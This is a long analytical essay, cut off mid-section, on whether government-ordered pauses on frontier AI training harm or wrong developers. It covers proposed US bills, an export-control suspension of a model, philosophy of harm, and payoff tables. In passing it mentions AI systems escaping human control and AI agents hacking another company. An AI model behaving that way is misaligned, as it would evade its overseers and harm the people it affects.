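# Do forced pauses on AI development wrong the developers subject to them?

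## What a forced pause is, and the difference between harming and wronging

A forced pause on AI development is an enforceable order from a public authority to stop training or releasing frontier AI systems for a time. To train a model, a company runs very large amounts of computation over data. Frontier training produces systems at least as capable as the strongest that already exist, and only a few companies do it. The case for a forced pause usually rests on dangers to everyone else, such as cyberattacks, weapons, and systems that escape human control. Whether the order harms the developer (the company that trains the system) is a separate question, as is whether it wrongs the developer. Either answer might depend on whether the developer would have paused anyway.

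A forced pause, unlike a promise, can be enforced. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord on AI with President Trump. It is voluntary and mostly concerns internal and external safety auditors, as AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A company that ignored the accord would break its word, but no official could use the accord to make the company stop.

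### What an order can prohibit

A regulator who wants to halt training needs a threshold that inspectors can check, and legislators have mostly used compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would in its House version pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. A fixed threshold can cover a large but harmless model and miss a smaller, more dangerous one, and it becomes outdated as AI advances. The Sanders–Casar bill would have an official adjust its threshold every year.

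A block on release does not restrict training. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed one in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). A company could still finish a model and use it in-house, perhaps to help build the next one, while it waited for permission to sell. In March 2026, Sanders proposed a bill that targets an earlier stage by stopping the construction of new data centers until Congress passes AI safeguards (US Senate, 2026). That would limit training only indirectly, since a company that already had enough chips could continue.

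Who has to stop also matters. A company ordered to pause alone loses both time and competitive position, because its rivals keep working. A pause on all companies delays everyone but roughly preserves their ranking. The ranking can still shift because a developer two weeks from the end of a training run loses more than one that has just finished, and a national order does not bind competitors abroad.

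### Powers in force and powers proposed

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models, under which it can require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. This power covers only the European market, so a company shut out of Europe this way could go on training in California.

For most of 2026, US federal policy favored voluntary measures over mandatory ones. Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a framework for developers to voluntarily submit models for government testing before release, and it rules out any mandatory approval process, as The Decoder reported in *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. OpenAI responded by calling for mandatory testing, which would apply to its own models. The Decoder suspected that both safety concerns and business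 interest motivated OpenAI, since mandatory reviews favor large, well-funded companies.

Of the bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure for stopping a developer. The text published by Rep. Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes this as a present or impending risk that the model materially contributes to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a loss of control.

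The Secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. It would last at most 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify it. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time with a new finding each time. The first two orders together would last at most 135 days, so a six-month halt would require at least one renewal. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. An order would name one developer and particular models, and by default it would also cover modified versions and later models that the developer trained in substantial part on the named model's outputs. The developer could presumably keep training an unrelated model, so an order would be narrower than a general halt on frontier training.

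The Sanders–Casar bill would impose a general halt on the training, modification and fine-tuning of all covered systems, and on the release of those already finished, until a new federal department was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place. The pause would have no fixed end date, so its length would depend on how fast the government hired people and wrote rules. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists prison terms of up to 20 years for people who violate or circumvent the pause and "the corporate death penalty" for companies. The bill would also commit the US to seeking international agreements against superintelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks), through which a halt could eventually reach developers in other countries.

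Other proposals fall in between. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would restrict only models capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs more capable AI, until federal guardrails exist, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

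None of these bills was law in early December 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, and that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, possibly without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. But Trump dislikes anything that might slow the industry, and the Democratic majorities fall well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. A statutory halt on training in the US before 2029 would probably need either his signature or many Republican votes.

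### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The nearest real case arose under a different body of law, export control. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which went only to a small group of cyber-defense partners. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals inside or outside the US, including its own foreign-national employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the directive. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an article by lawyers in the National Law Review, called it the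 first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

So the government did compel the suspension, although its directive covered only foreign nationals and Anthropic switched the models off for everybody. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. If that is right, a total shutdown was the only way to obey. Anthropic also seems unlikely to have done this unprompted, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

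Commerce imposed the controls because researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that less capable models, its own and its competitors', could find the same software vulnerabilities. Anthropic is an interested party, and it says the directive gave no details of the government's concern, so there is little from the government to compare with its account. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and access returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

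This was a forced pause on release, or more exactly a forced recall. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it had to stop training, and its older models stayed on sale. Locking foreign staff out of the company's two newest models may have slowed some research, but that would be a side effect. The loss fell on a finished product, whose paying customers could switch to a competitor the same day. A developer under a training halt keeps its current customers but loses time on a product that nobody can buy yet, and that loss is much harder to estimate. Anthropic also had to stop while its rivals kept selling. The pause lasted less than three weeks, whereas serious proposals for a training halt run to months or have no end date.

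The procedure also differed from the FRONTIER Act's, which would require stated grounds, conditions for lifting the order and a hearing on request. Going by Anthropic's description of the jailbreak, the Fable case would probably not have met the bill's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this directive did not meet that standard.

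### Harm and wrong

That objection is about the process behind the order, not the money. If the order had come through a process Anthropic considered fair, the company would have lost the same customers over the same 18 days, but by its own stated principle it would have had much less to complain about. The size of a loss doesn't determine how just a complaint about it is, so moral philosophers distinguish harming someone from wronging them.

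To *harm* someone is to adversely affect their interests or well-being. Accounts differ on what makes an effect adverse, but many compare how the person fares with how they would have fared otherwise, so it matters what a developer would have done without the order. To *wrong* someone is to treat them in a way they have a justified moral complaint against. An act can do both, neither, or either one without the other.

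- **Harm that wrongs.** A thief takes a courier's bicycle, and the courier loses a week's earnings.
- **Harm that does not wrong.** A better bakery opens across the street from an old one and takes half its customers. The old baker is worse off, perhaps ruined, but had no claim on those customers and has no complaint against the newcomer for competing fairly.
- **Wrong without harm.** A man lets himself into his neighbor's flat while she is away, looks around, touches nothing and leaves. She never finds out and her life goes no worse for it. She still had the right to decide who came in, and he ignored it.
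- **Neither.** Someone paints their own kitchen yellow.

Only the trespass example is contested. A critic can say that the neighbor has an interest in controlling her home, and that the visit set back this interest and so harmed her without her knowledge. But if every violation of a right sets back an interest in not having that right violated, saying that someone was harmed adds nothing to saying that she was wronged. It seems better to treat harming and wronging as separate questions.

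A forced pause could in principle fall under any of the four headings. Someone who defends pauses will say the developer is in the old baker's position, because it loses something, maybe a great deal, but never had a claim to run that kind of risk with other people's lives. A developer that would have stopped anyway may be closer to the neighbor, who lost nothing although someone else made a decision that was hers to make, or to the yellow kitchen owner's neighbors, who had nothing to complain about. Whether the developer lost anything does not by itself settle whether the pause wronged it or whether the public owes it compensation.

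### Three developers under one order

Suppose a regulator orders every developer in its jurisdiction to stop frontier training for six months. The order takes effect for all of them on the same day, and the regulator can check that they comply and punish those that don't. The order covers only training, so developers may keep selling the models they have already released.

The *unwilling developer* would have kept training without the pause. It thinks the danger is exaggerated or that it can manage it, and it had planned a training run for those months.

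Before it heard of any order, the *already-pausing developer* had decided to stop for the same six months, and it would have kept to that decision. AI companies voluntarily paused some of their work in 2026, which makes this case less far-fetched.

The *conditional developer* would like to pause but would have done so only if its rivals did, because it does not want to fall behind them.

All three get the same letter on the same morning and shut down the same kind of work. An inspector who visited a month later could not tell them apart.

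## Who could be harmed: the company, its investors and its staff

When a regulator orders a company to pause, the "developer" that might be harmed could be the company itself, as distinct from anyone in it, the investors who own it, or the people who do the work. A six-month pause might lower the share price, frustrate one researcher and please another, so no single answer about harm covers all of them.

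Anthropic is a useful example because it had to disclose a lot about itself before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders can't outvote either the founders or the trust. Amazon and Google each own a stake worth over $100 billion. So an objection from Anthropic to a pause order could come from the seven co-founders, even though most of the money at stake belongs to other people and companies.

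### The company as an agent

Some philosophers think a company can have aims of its own. List and Pettit, in *Group agency* (2011), argue that certain organized groups really are agents, over and above their members. List's *Group Responsibility* (2019) gives three conditions for being an agent: having something that works like beliefs, having something that works like goals, and acting on the goals in light of the beliefs. A company can meet these conditions through its accounts, plans and procedures, unlike a crowd of pedestrians who happen to be on the same street.

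List argues that a group can reach a decision that none of its members supports, so "the company wants to train" need not be shorthand for what its directors want. His example is a court of three judges, but the same can happen on a board of three directors. Suppose the directors agree that the company should start a training run only if the model will be safe enough, the run is worth its cost and there are enough chips.

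| | Safe enough? | Worth the cost? | Enough chips? | Start the run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director privately thinks the run should not go ahead, but if the board votes on the three questions and follows the results, the company starts the run. A forced pause would then be against the company's will, yet it would give every director the outcome he or she thought right. Any plan the pause frustrated would therefore be the company's rather than any director's.

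That makes the company an agent in List's sense, but it doesn't show that the order harmed the company. List notes that even a thermostat can count as meeting the three conditions, and nobody thinks switching off a thermostat harms it.

### Whether a company has any well-being

*Can a Corporation be Worthy of Moral Consideration?* (Silver, 2018) makes the fullest case that companies matter for their own sake. Silver starts by observing that profit and a growing market share are good for a business, while heavy debt and desperate acquisitions are bad for it. He adds that something can benefit a company in the long run without benefiting any of its current members, because its shareholders, staff and customers might all be replaced before the benefit arrives.

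This second point seems weaker than Silver needs, because the benefit still reaches people, namely the later shareholders, staff and customers. A better example would be one in which a company gains and no person ever does, but it is hard to describe such a case so that the gain seems to matter.

Silver then considers five accounts of what gives something moral standing: having ends, practical reasoning, caring about things, feeling pleasure and pain, and conscious experience. He argues that anyone who accepts that companies are agents should think they qualify on the first four, and should at least be unsure about consciousness. Companies are so unlike us that we might fail to notice their experiences if they had any, and we would then be mistreating a whole class of beings.

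List accepts that companies are agents but denies that they matter for their own sake, because he thinks only something with conscious experience, or the potential for it, can matter in that way. Consciousness appears to require very dense feedback within a single system, like that in the human cortex, and organizations have nothing comparable. He allows that a whole population linked up to imitate the neurons of one brain might be an exception, but calls this science fiction. List seems to have the stronger argument. Silver's works best against people who think that anything that functions like a mind has experiences, and List isn't one of them. But the science of consciousness is unsettled, so List's conclusion is only probable.

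Another option is to deny that a company must be conscious to be harmed. Vaidya, in *Do Corporations Deserve Moral Consideration?* (2025), rejects Silver's appeal to sentience but reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that companies are intelligent systems with preferences. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) defends the related claim that something could have well-being without being conscious. If both are right, an order that stops a company from doing what it prefers could harm the company directly. A drawback of this view is that it implies closing down a firm would be bad for the firm itself, in addition to any effect on people.

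Silver tries to soften that consequence. Companies don't fear death, he writes, and may readily agree to a takeover and break-up at the right price. They might instead value the security of their assets and their ability to return profits to shareholders. But even on this view, which is generous to companies, a forced pause mostly sets back their ability to make money for other people. *How Group Lives Go Well* (2025), which attributes well-being to groups, also connects it closely to the progress that members make.

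For practical purposes, a judge can treat harm to the company as harm to people. The company's accounts show how large the loss is, but someone still has to work out who bears it.

### Investors

Shareholders would bear much of the loss from a forced pause. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter before its filing came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A company that depends this heavily on new models could lose a lot in a six-month halt. The loss would be smaller if rivals had nothing new to sell either. But Yeni Safak also cites an estimate that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by only about four months, so foreign developers not subject to the halt might catch up before it ended.

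The company would also have to keep paying its bills during the halt. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within 12 months, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. If the payments are spread evenly, about $35 billion would come due during the halt. Some of that computing serves existing customers, so not all of it would be wasted. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic and also sell it cloud computing, so they would lose as shareholders but still be paid as suppliers. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites a report that Anthropic must pay the two companies a total of over $200 billion over the life of the contracts, however much computing it uses.

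Suppose an investor bought a share at the offer price of $83 and a pause order then pushed the price down to $70. The investor is $13 worse off, but a share entitles its holder to a portion of whatever profit the company makes, not to any particular price. They lost money on a risky stake, much as they would have if a competitor had released a better model.

An investor has a different kind of complaint if someone takes or withholds what is already theirs. The state might confiscate their shares without payment. The company might declare a dividend and not pay it, or hide a coming halt from the people buying its stock. Only in the confiscation case does the investor have a complaint against the state. If a halt caused Anthropic to miss a payment to its bondholders, they would lose money that Anthropic owed them, but the regulator never promised it to them. (With $131.8 billion in cash and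 short-term investments at the end of September, Anthropic would be unlikely to default in six months.)

Defenders of a pause might also point out that investors knew the risks. Anthropic's filing has 93 pages of them, including "sweeping regulatory responses" to a serious accident at any AI company (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' interests against its stated mission (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). On the day the shares began trading, its chief executive said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

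Investors who were warned of a possible halt may still have a complaint if one happens, just as a shopkeeper who knows that thieves work his street still has a complaint when they rob him. But the warnings do show that buyers were free not to invest, and that the price they paid probably reflected some chance of a halt. Whether a loss wrongs them depends on whether they had a claim to what they lost, and buying a share in a frontier developer does not by itself give anyone a claim to uninterrupted training.

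### Researchers whose pay continues

Staff are often investors too. When Anthropic went public, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, but most existing holders had to keep much of the rest for up to 180 days, according to The Tech Portal. A halt that began that day would have lasted about as long as this restriction. A halt can also harm a researcher who owns no shares and receives her full salary throughout.

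A researcher at a paused company most obviously loses the work she chose. She might have taken the job to train the most capable models in the world, and she now spends six months testing old ones. If she finds the new work dull, that is a real but modest setback. Her manager could have done the same to her by cancelling the training run to save money, and few people would say that this wronged her. She accepted her manager's authority over such decisions when she took the job, but whether the state has comparable authority is a separate question.

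She might also lose an achievement. Suppose she has spent two years on a new training method, and a halt blocks the run that would show whether it works. Usually the halt would only postpone the achievement. But someone whose contract or visa runs out before work resumes may never get the chance, so the same halt can harm one member of a team much more than another.

A role in a discovery is harder to postpone, because only one group can be first. If only one country's developers stop, a researcher abroad may make the discovery before they resume work.

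AI could make this worse. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that the company relies on its own technology to produce future models. If AI systems soon do most of the research, people may have only a few years left to make important discoveries themselves, and six months is a large part of that. But a general halt would probably also delay the point when AI takes over the work, so the researcher might lose little of that time and just have it later.

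### Different verdicts on one order

Suppose a company's value falls by 8% when it is ordered to pause. One of its researchers holds $1 million of its stock, so she loses $80,000 on paper. But she is glad about the order, having been one of the AI company employees who publicly asked for slower development. Her colleague holds no stock, thinks the danger is exaggerated, and has lost a training run he had planned for a year. The order harmed him but possibly not her, so a spokesperson who said it had harmed the company and everyone who works there might be wrong.

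Whether the order harmed her overall depends partly on why she wanted it. If she feared for her own life and her children's, a lower risk might be worth far more to her than $80,000. If she wanted it purely for the sake of strangers, she is like someone who gives a month's salary to charity and is poorer for it, even though he did what he wanted. So staff who wanted the halt may still have lost something when they got it, though it is hard for them to complain about what they asked for.

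### Wronging a company without harming it

If companies have no well-being, they can't strictly be harmed, but they might still be wronged. List thinks companies can hold rights, including rights to own property, make contracts and go to court. But these rights are *derivative*, because companies have them to make society work better for people, not because companies matter in themselves. A regulator would violate a right of this kind by denying a company a hearing that the law promised, whether or not the company lost money.

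Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, give an example of a wrong without a harm, in which someone takes undue risks with another person's interests and by luck nothing bad happens. This doesn't quite establish the claim about companies. The person put at risk could have been harmed, and the wrong consists in taking that risk. The woman whose neighbor walked around her flat could also have been harmed. If a company has no well-being, it has no interests of its own to put at risk.

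A better way to test the claim is to imagine a company with no shareholders, staff, customers or creditors, which exists only as a name in a register. If an official orders it to stop training without the required hearing, the official has broken the law, but it is hard to find anyone who has been wronged. Suppose instead that the company has shareholders and staff, and that all of them welcome the halt. Skipping the hearing leaves nobody in the company worse off, but there does seem to be a legitimate complaint. The shareholders and staff rely on officials following the rules, whether or not they like a particular result, and so does every other company that might receive a similar order.

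So a regulator can wrong a company without making anyone worse off in that instance, but only in a derivative sense. The company can bring the complaint, but the complaint matters because of the people the right exists to protect. List would ask whether any right a company claims serves human society. He doubts, for instance, that corporate free-speech rights like those the US Supreme Court recognized in *Citizens United* do.

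Anyone who complains about a forced pause should say whose interests it set back. Saying that the pause cost the developer $40 billion, for example, is incomplete without saying how much of that fell on shareholders, how much fell on staff with stock, and whether either group had a claim to the money. If they complain about a lost project, they should name the researchers who wanted to do it. If they complain that there was no hearing, they need not show any loss, but they should still identify the people the hearing was meant to protect.

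## Working out what would have happened without the order

The unwilling, already-pausing and conditional developers all behave the same way under the order. If it harms one of them more than another, the difference has to come from what each would have done without it. Many philosophers define harm entirely by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Carlson, in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, thinks this is probably the most widely held view of harm, though he argues against it.

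### The counterfactual account

On the counterfactual account stated in *Doing Harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2023), an event harms someone if and only if they would have been better off without it. On the matching account of benefit, an event benefits someone if they would have been worse off without it. The size of a harm is the difference between how well off the person would have been and how well off they were.

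A developer loses from a pause if it ends up worse off than it would have been without the order, whether or not it is worse off than before. One whose revenue doubles has still lost something if its revenue would otherwise have tripled, while one whose revenue falls may have lost nothing if a recession would have cut it by the same amount anyway.

One attraction of the account is that it explains very different harms in the same way. A broken leg causes pain, while a missed promotion painlessly deprives someone of something good, but both leave the person worse off than they would have been. Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, argues that harm essentially involves this kind of comparison, and that the right comparison depends on context, as it does for other claims about what would have happened. Feit (2023) defends and extends the account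 in his book *Bad Things*. According to University at Buffalo's *Oxford University Press to publish book by Neil Feit*, his main addition is that two events can together harm someone even if neither does so alone, which matters when a second cause would have had the same effect without the first.

To apply the account to a pause, a judge works out how the following months would have gone if everything before the order had still happened but the regulator had not issued it. Suppose the regulator acted because one company's AI agents had hacked another company. Without the order, the hack would still have happened, and it might still have scared off customers and pushed up insurance premiums. A developer can easily overstate its loss by comparing its paused year with one in which nobody had any reason to worry about AI.

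It also matters which event the judge removes. A shareholder who asks what the order cost might mean this particular order or any government action at all. If the regulator would otherwise have chosen a nine-month halt, the six-month order looks like a benefit on the first reading and a loss on the second. Klocksiem would say that the context decides which reading applies. Carlson denies that this flexibility rescues the account from its difficulties. In a dispute over money, the flexibility would also let each side pick the reading that suits it, so the judge should say at the start which event the comparison removes.

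### Scoring the developers

Suppose we score how well a developer's owners and staff are doing a year after the order would take effect. The score is 100 if every developer keeps training, 90 if they all pause for six months, and 70 if only this one pauses. Pausing alone scores lowest because customers leave for rivals with newer models. The numbers are invented, but their order seems realistic.

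Without the order, the unwilling developer would have trained along with everybody else, so a general order takes it from 100 to 90 and it loses 10. If the order bound only that developer, it would lose 30. The already-pausing developer would have stopped while its rivals carried on, leaving it at 70. An order that binds only that developer keeps it there, so it loses nothing. An order that also binds its rivals raises it to 90, so it gains 20.

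These scores leave out the risk of a serious accident, which is the reason for wanting a pause. An accident could hurt the developer as well as the public. It could lead to lawsuits, lost customers or a government shutdown, and in the worst case it could kill the company's owners and employees. Suppose the developer's expected loss from accidents (each possible loss multiplied by its probability, added together) is 25 if everyone trains and 5 if everyone pauses. If only one developer pauses, most of the danger remains, so suppose the figure is 20.

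| Developer | Who the order binds | Change, ignoring accidents | Score without the order | Score with the order | Change, including accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | Everyone | −10 | 100 − 25 = 75 | 90 − 5 = 85 | +10 |
| Unwilling | Only this developer | −30 | 100 − 25 = 75 | 70 − 20 = 50 | −25 |
| Already pausing | Everyone | +20 | 70 − 20 = 50 | 90 − 5 = 85 | +35 |
| Already pausing | Only this developer | 0 | 70 − 20 = 50 | 70 − 20 = 50 | 0 |

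So the unwilling developer's loss of 10 under a general order becomes a gain of 10, whatever the developer believes. A locked gate likewise benefits a hiker who is sure that a rotten bridge is sound.

More generally, if the expected accident loss is *a* when everyone trains and *b* when everyone pauses, a general order changes the unwilling developer's score by (*a* − *b*) − 10. The developer benefits if the pause cuts its expected accident loss by more than 10. If it is right that people exaggerate the danger, and in fact *a* is 4 and *b* is 1, the order lowers its score by 7. The disagreement about harm between this developer and the regulator is therefore mostly a factual one about accidents.

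There are two reasons to think 25 is too high. First, the figure should include only what the developer would lose, and other people would bear almost all the losses from some accidents. Investors can't lose more than they invested, at least as investors. Second, a six-month pause might only postpone an accident, in which case scoring the outcome after one year makes the pause look better than it is. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that extra time would let researchers make AI safer, but whether it does depends on how they use it.

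The calculation may also leave out costs of the pause. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that not building superintelligence is also dangerous, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. A researcher with a terminal illness might lose far more from a six-month delay than her share of the company's 10 points.

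### Expected and actual results

Suppose a developer would lose 100 points if an accident happened, and the chance of an accident is 25% if everyone trains and 5% if everyone pauses. Suppose also that any accident that happens despite the pause would have happened without it. If everyone trains, the developer's expected loss from an accident is 25 points, but its actual loss will be either 100 points or none.

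Then in 80 cases out of 100, the order prevents nothing and leaves the unwilling developer 10 points worse off. In the other 20, it prevents an accident and leaves the developer 90 points better off. On average the developer gains 10 points, but the order will most likely have harmed it.

Someone who hides a drunk friend's car keys is in a similar position. Most drunk drivers get home without a crash, so hiding the keys probably just costs the friend a taxi fare, but it is still the right thing to do for him.

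The counterfactual account defines harm by how someone would have fared, rather than how they could have expected to fare. So actual results should count when judging whether the order harmed the developer, but expected results should count when judging whether the regulator had good reason to issue it, because those were all the regulator had at the time.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the order. A pause that ends without an accident doesn't show that training would have been safe, just as the friend's safe taxi ride doesn't show that he could have driven safely. If foreign developers trained similar systems during those months without trouble, that would be some evidence of safety. And if an accident depends on chance, there may be no fact about whether one would have happened. A judge will usually have to rely on probabilities, and should then distinguish between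 finding that the order probably harmed the developer and finding that it was a good bet for the developer.

### Evidence that a developer would have paused

Once an order exists, what a developer says it would have done otherwise may depend on what it stands to gain. If the state compensates developers for lost training, they all have a reason to say they would have trained, while those that want to look responsible have a reason to say they would have paused. What a developer said and did before it expected an order is better evidence.

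The best evidence that a developer would have paused anyway would be a decision that required it to give something up. Its board might have set dates for the pause, moved researchers to other work and resold the computing capacity it no longer needed. A company with computing bills as large as Anthropic's could hardly plan a six-month stop to frontier training without leaving some record of what it meant to do with the computers.

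The pause also has to match the order in length and scope. AI companies paused some of their work in 2026, but halting one kind of training for a few weeks is mainly evidence about that kind of training and those weeks. If a company resumed as soon as it had fixed a particular problem, this may even suggest that it would not have stopped for six months. A developer that would have paused for two of the six months should count as pausing anyway for those two and as unwilling for the other four.

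Public statements are harder to interpret. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models, as White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. He said OpenAI's hack of the AI startup Hugging Face and signs of recursive self-improvement across the industry had helped convince him. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, although Hassabis thought parts of it needed another look.

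The essay is some evidence that Anthropic would have slowed down without an order, because doing so would probably cost it money. But slowing down is different from stopping, and Amodei wrote that progress "will still seem fast". According to White, the step Anthropic planned to go ahead with was letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. A company can do that and still train at full speed. Much of the rest of Amodei's plan depends on others, since it involves companies working together, companies in democratic countries coordinating their safety standards, and governments eventually reaching international agreements.

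Anthropic's other conduct also gives some reason to doubt that it would have paused without an order. Amodei reportedly resisted requests to pull Fable 5 before the government forced the company to act, and White says the company chose not to submit a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing. Both cases suggest that Anthropic doesn't always do what governments ask when it is free to refuse, though neither shows that it would refuse to pause training. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic, feared that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. He would have had less reason to leave if he had expected the company to stop by itself.

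Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported independent evaluators, but said that companies need to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI". On this evidence, Microsoft looks more like the unwilling developer and Anthropic more like the conditional one. None of these companies had committed to a six-month halt regardless of what its rivals did.

When the evidence doesn't settle whether the developer would have paused alone, a judge can assign that a probability, *p*. Ignoring accidents, a general order gives the developer an expected change of 20*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 30*p* − 10, which is positive whenever *p* is more than a third. So a developer that truthfully says it was undecided about pausing alone probably can't also claim that it could expect to lose from a general order. If we include accidents, the developer in this example gains whether or not it would have paused alone.

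### The developer that waits for its rivals

To see how the conditional developer would behave without an order, suppose there are two developers with the same payoffs. A developer that trains alone would win some of its rival's customers but would also anger governments and lose staff who wanted a pause. Suppose these effects cancel out, so that it scores 100 before accidents and 80 after. The other scores come from the table above. In each cell, the developer's score comes first and its rival's second.

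| | Rival pauses | Rival trains |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 85, 85 | 50, 80 |
| Developer trains | 80, 50 | 75, 75 |

If the rival pauses, the developer does better by pausing too (85 rather than 80). If the rival trains, the developer does better by training (75 rather than 50). So there are two stable outcomes, and both developers prefer the one in which both pause.

They may still both end up training if each is unsure what the other will do. If a developer thinks its rival will pause with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 50 + 35*q* from pausing and 75 + 5*q* from training. Pausing is better only if *q* is above five sixths, or about 83%. A developer that thinks its rival is 70% likely to pause will keep training, even though it would rather they both paused. Two such companies could both train for years while truthfully saying that they want a pause.

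An enforceable order solves this problem because each developer can count on the other to stop. If they would otherwise have trained, the order moves both from 75 to 85. If they would have reached a deal by themselves, the order changes nothing. With a one-in-five chance of such a deal, the order would be worth an expected 8 points to each developer. Whether a developer that wanted this order also consented to it is a separate question.

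Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study a similar choice between two states that can either pause or race toward superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and ask how bad the catastrophe would have to be for a state to pause. Above a lower threshold of severity, a state pauses if its rival does, and above a higher one, it pauses even if its rival races. Between the two thresholds, when both states prefer a joint pause but neither trusts the other, the result depends on diplomacy. They find that a joint pause is easier to sustain if the winner of the race gains less over the loser, and that states are most tempted to race when they are almost level.

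The model fits the three developers well. The unwilling developer's fear of an accident is below both thresholds, the already-pausing developer's is above both, and the conditional developer's is in between. But the model comes from a preprint and is about states that care about survival and prosperity. A company can go bankrupt in a way that the United States can't, so it might need more fear, or more assurance, before it stopped.

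Some developers that say they would pause if everyone else did would keep training. Suppose that training alone is more profitable than the table assumes, scoring 120 before accidents and 100 after. The developer then does better by training whatever its rival does. It can still sincerely support an order that makes everyone pause, since 85 is better than 75, but if its rivals stopped voluntarily, it would keep training.

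This developer can also make a misleading claim of harm. It would have scored 100 if the regulator had sent letters to everyone else but not to it. So its own letter lowered its score by 15, although the order as a whole raised it by 10. Every developer with the same payoffs could make this claim, but they couldn't all have been the only one left out. If the regulator made a single decision to stop everybody, it seems fairer to measure harm against what would have happened without that whole decision.

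What a developer would have done without the order also depends on which rivals it had in mind. White reports that Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, accused American companies of "fearmongering" and said that China had no plans to slow down. If an American developer would have paused only if Chinese developers did too, an American order doesn't meet its condition. It would have trained without the order, and under the order it is close to pausing alone, so it could lose as much as 25 if the Chinese developers are strong enough to take its customers. The same company might therefore count as conditional under an international order and unwilling under a national one.

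### Whether a pause only withholds a benefit

A defender of the order might say that it doesn't harm even the unwilling developer, because the developer never had the profits it missed. Similarly, failing to give someone a present doesn't usually harm them.

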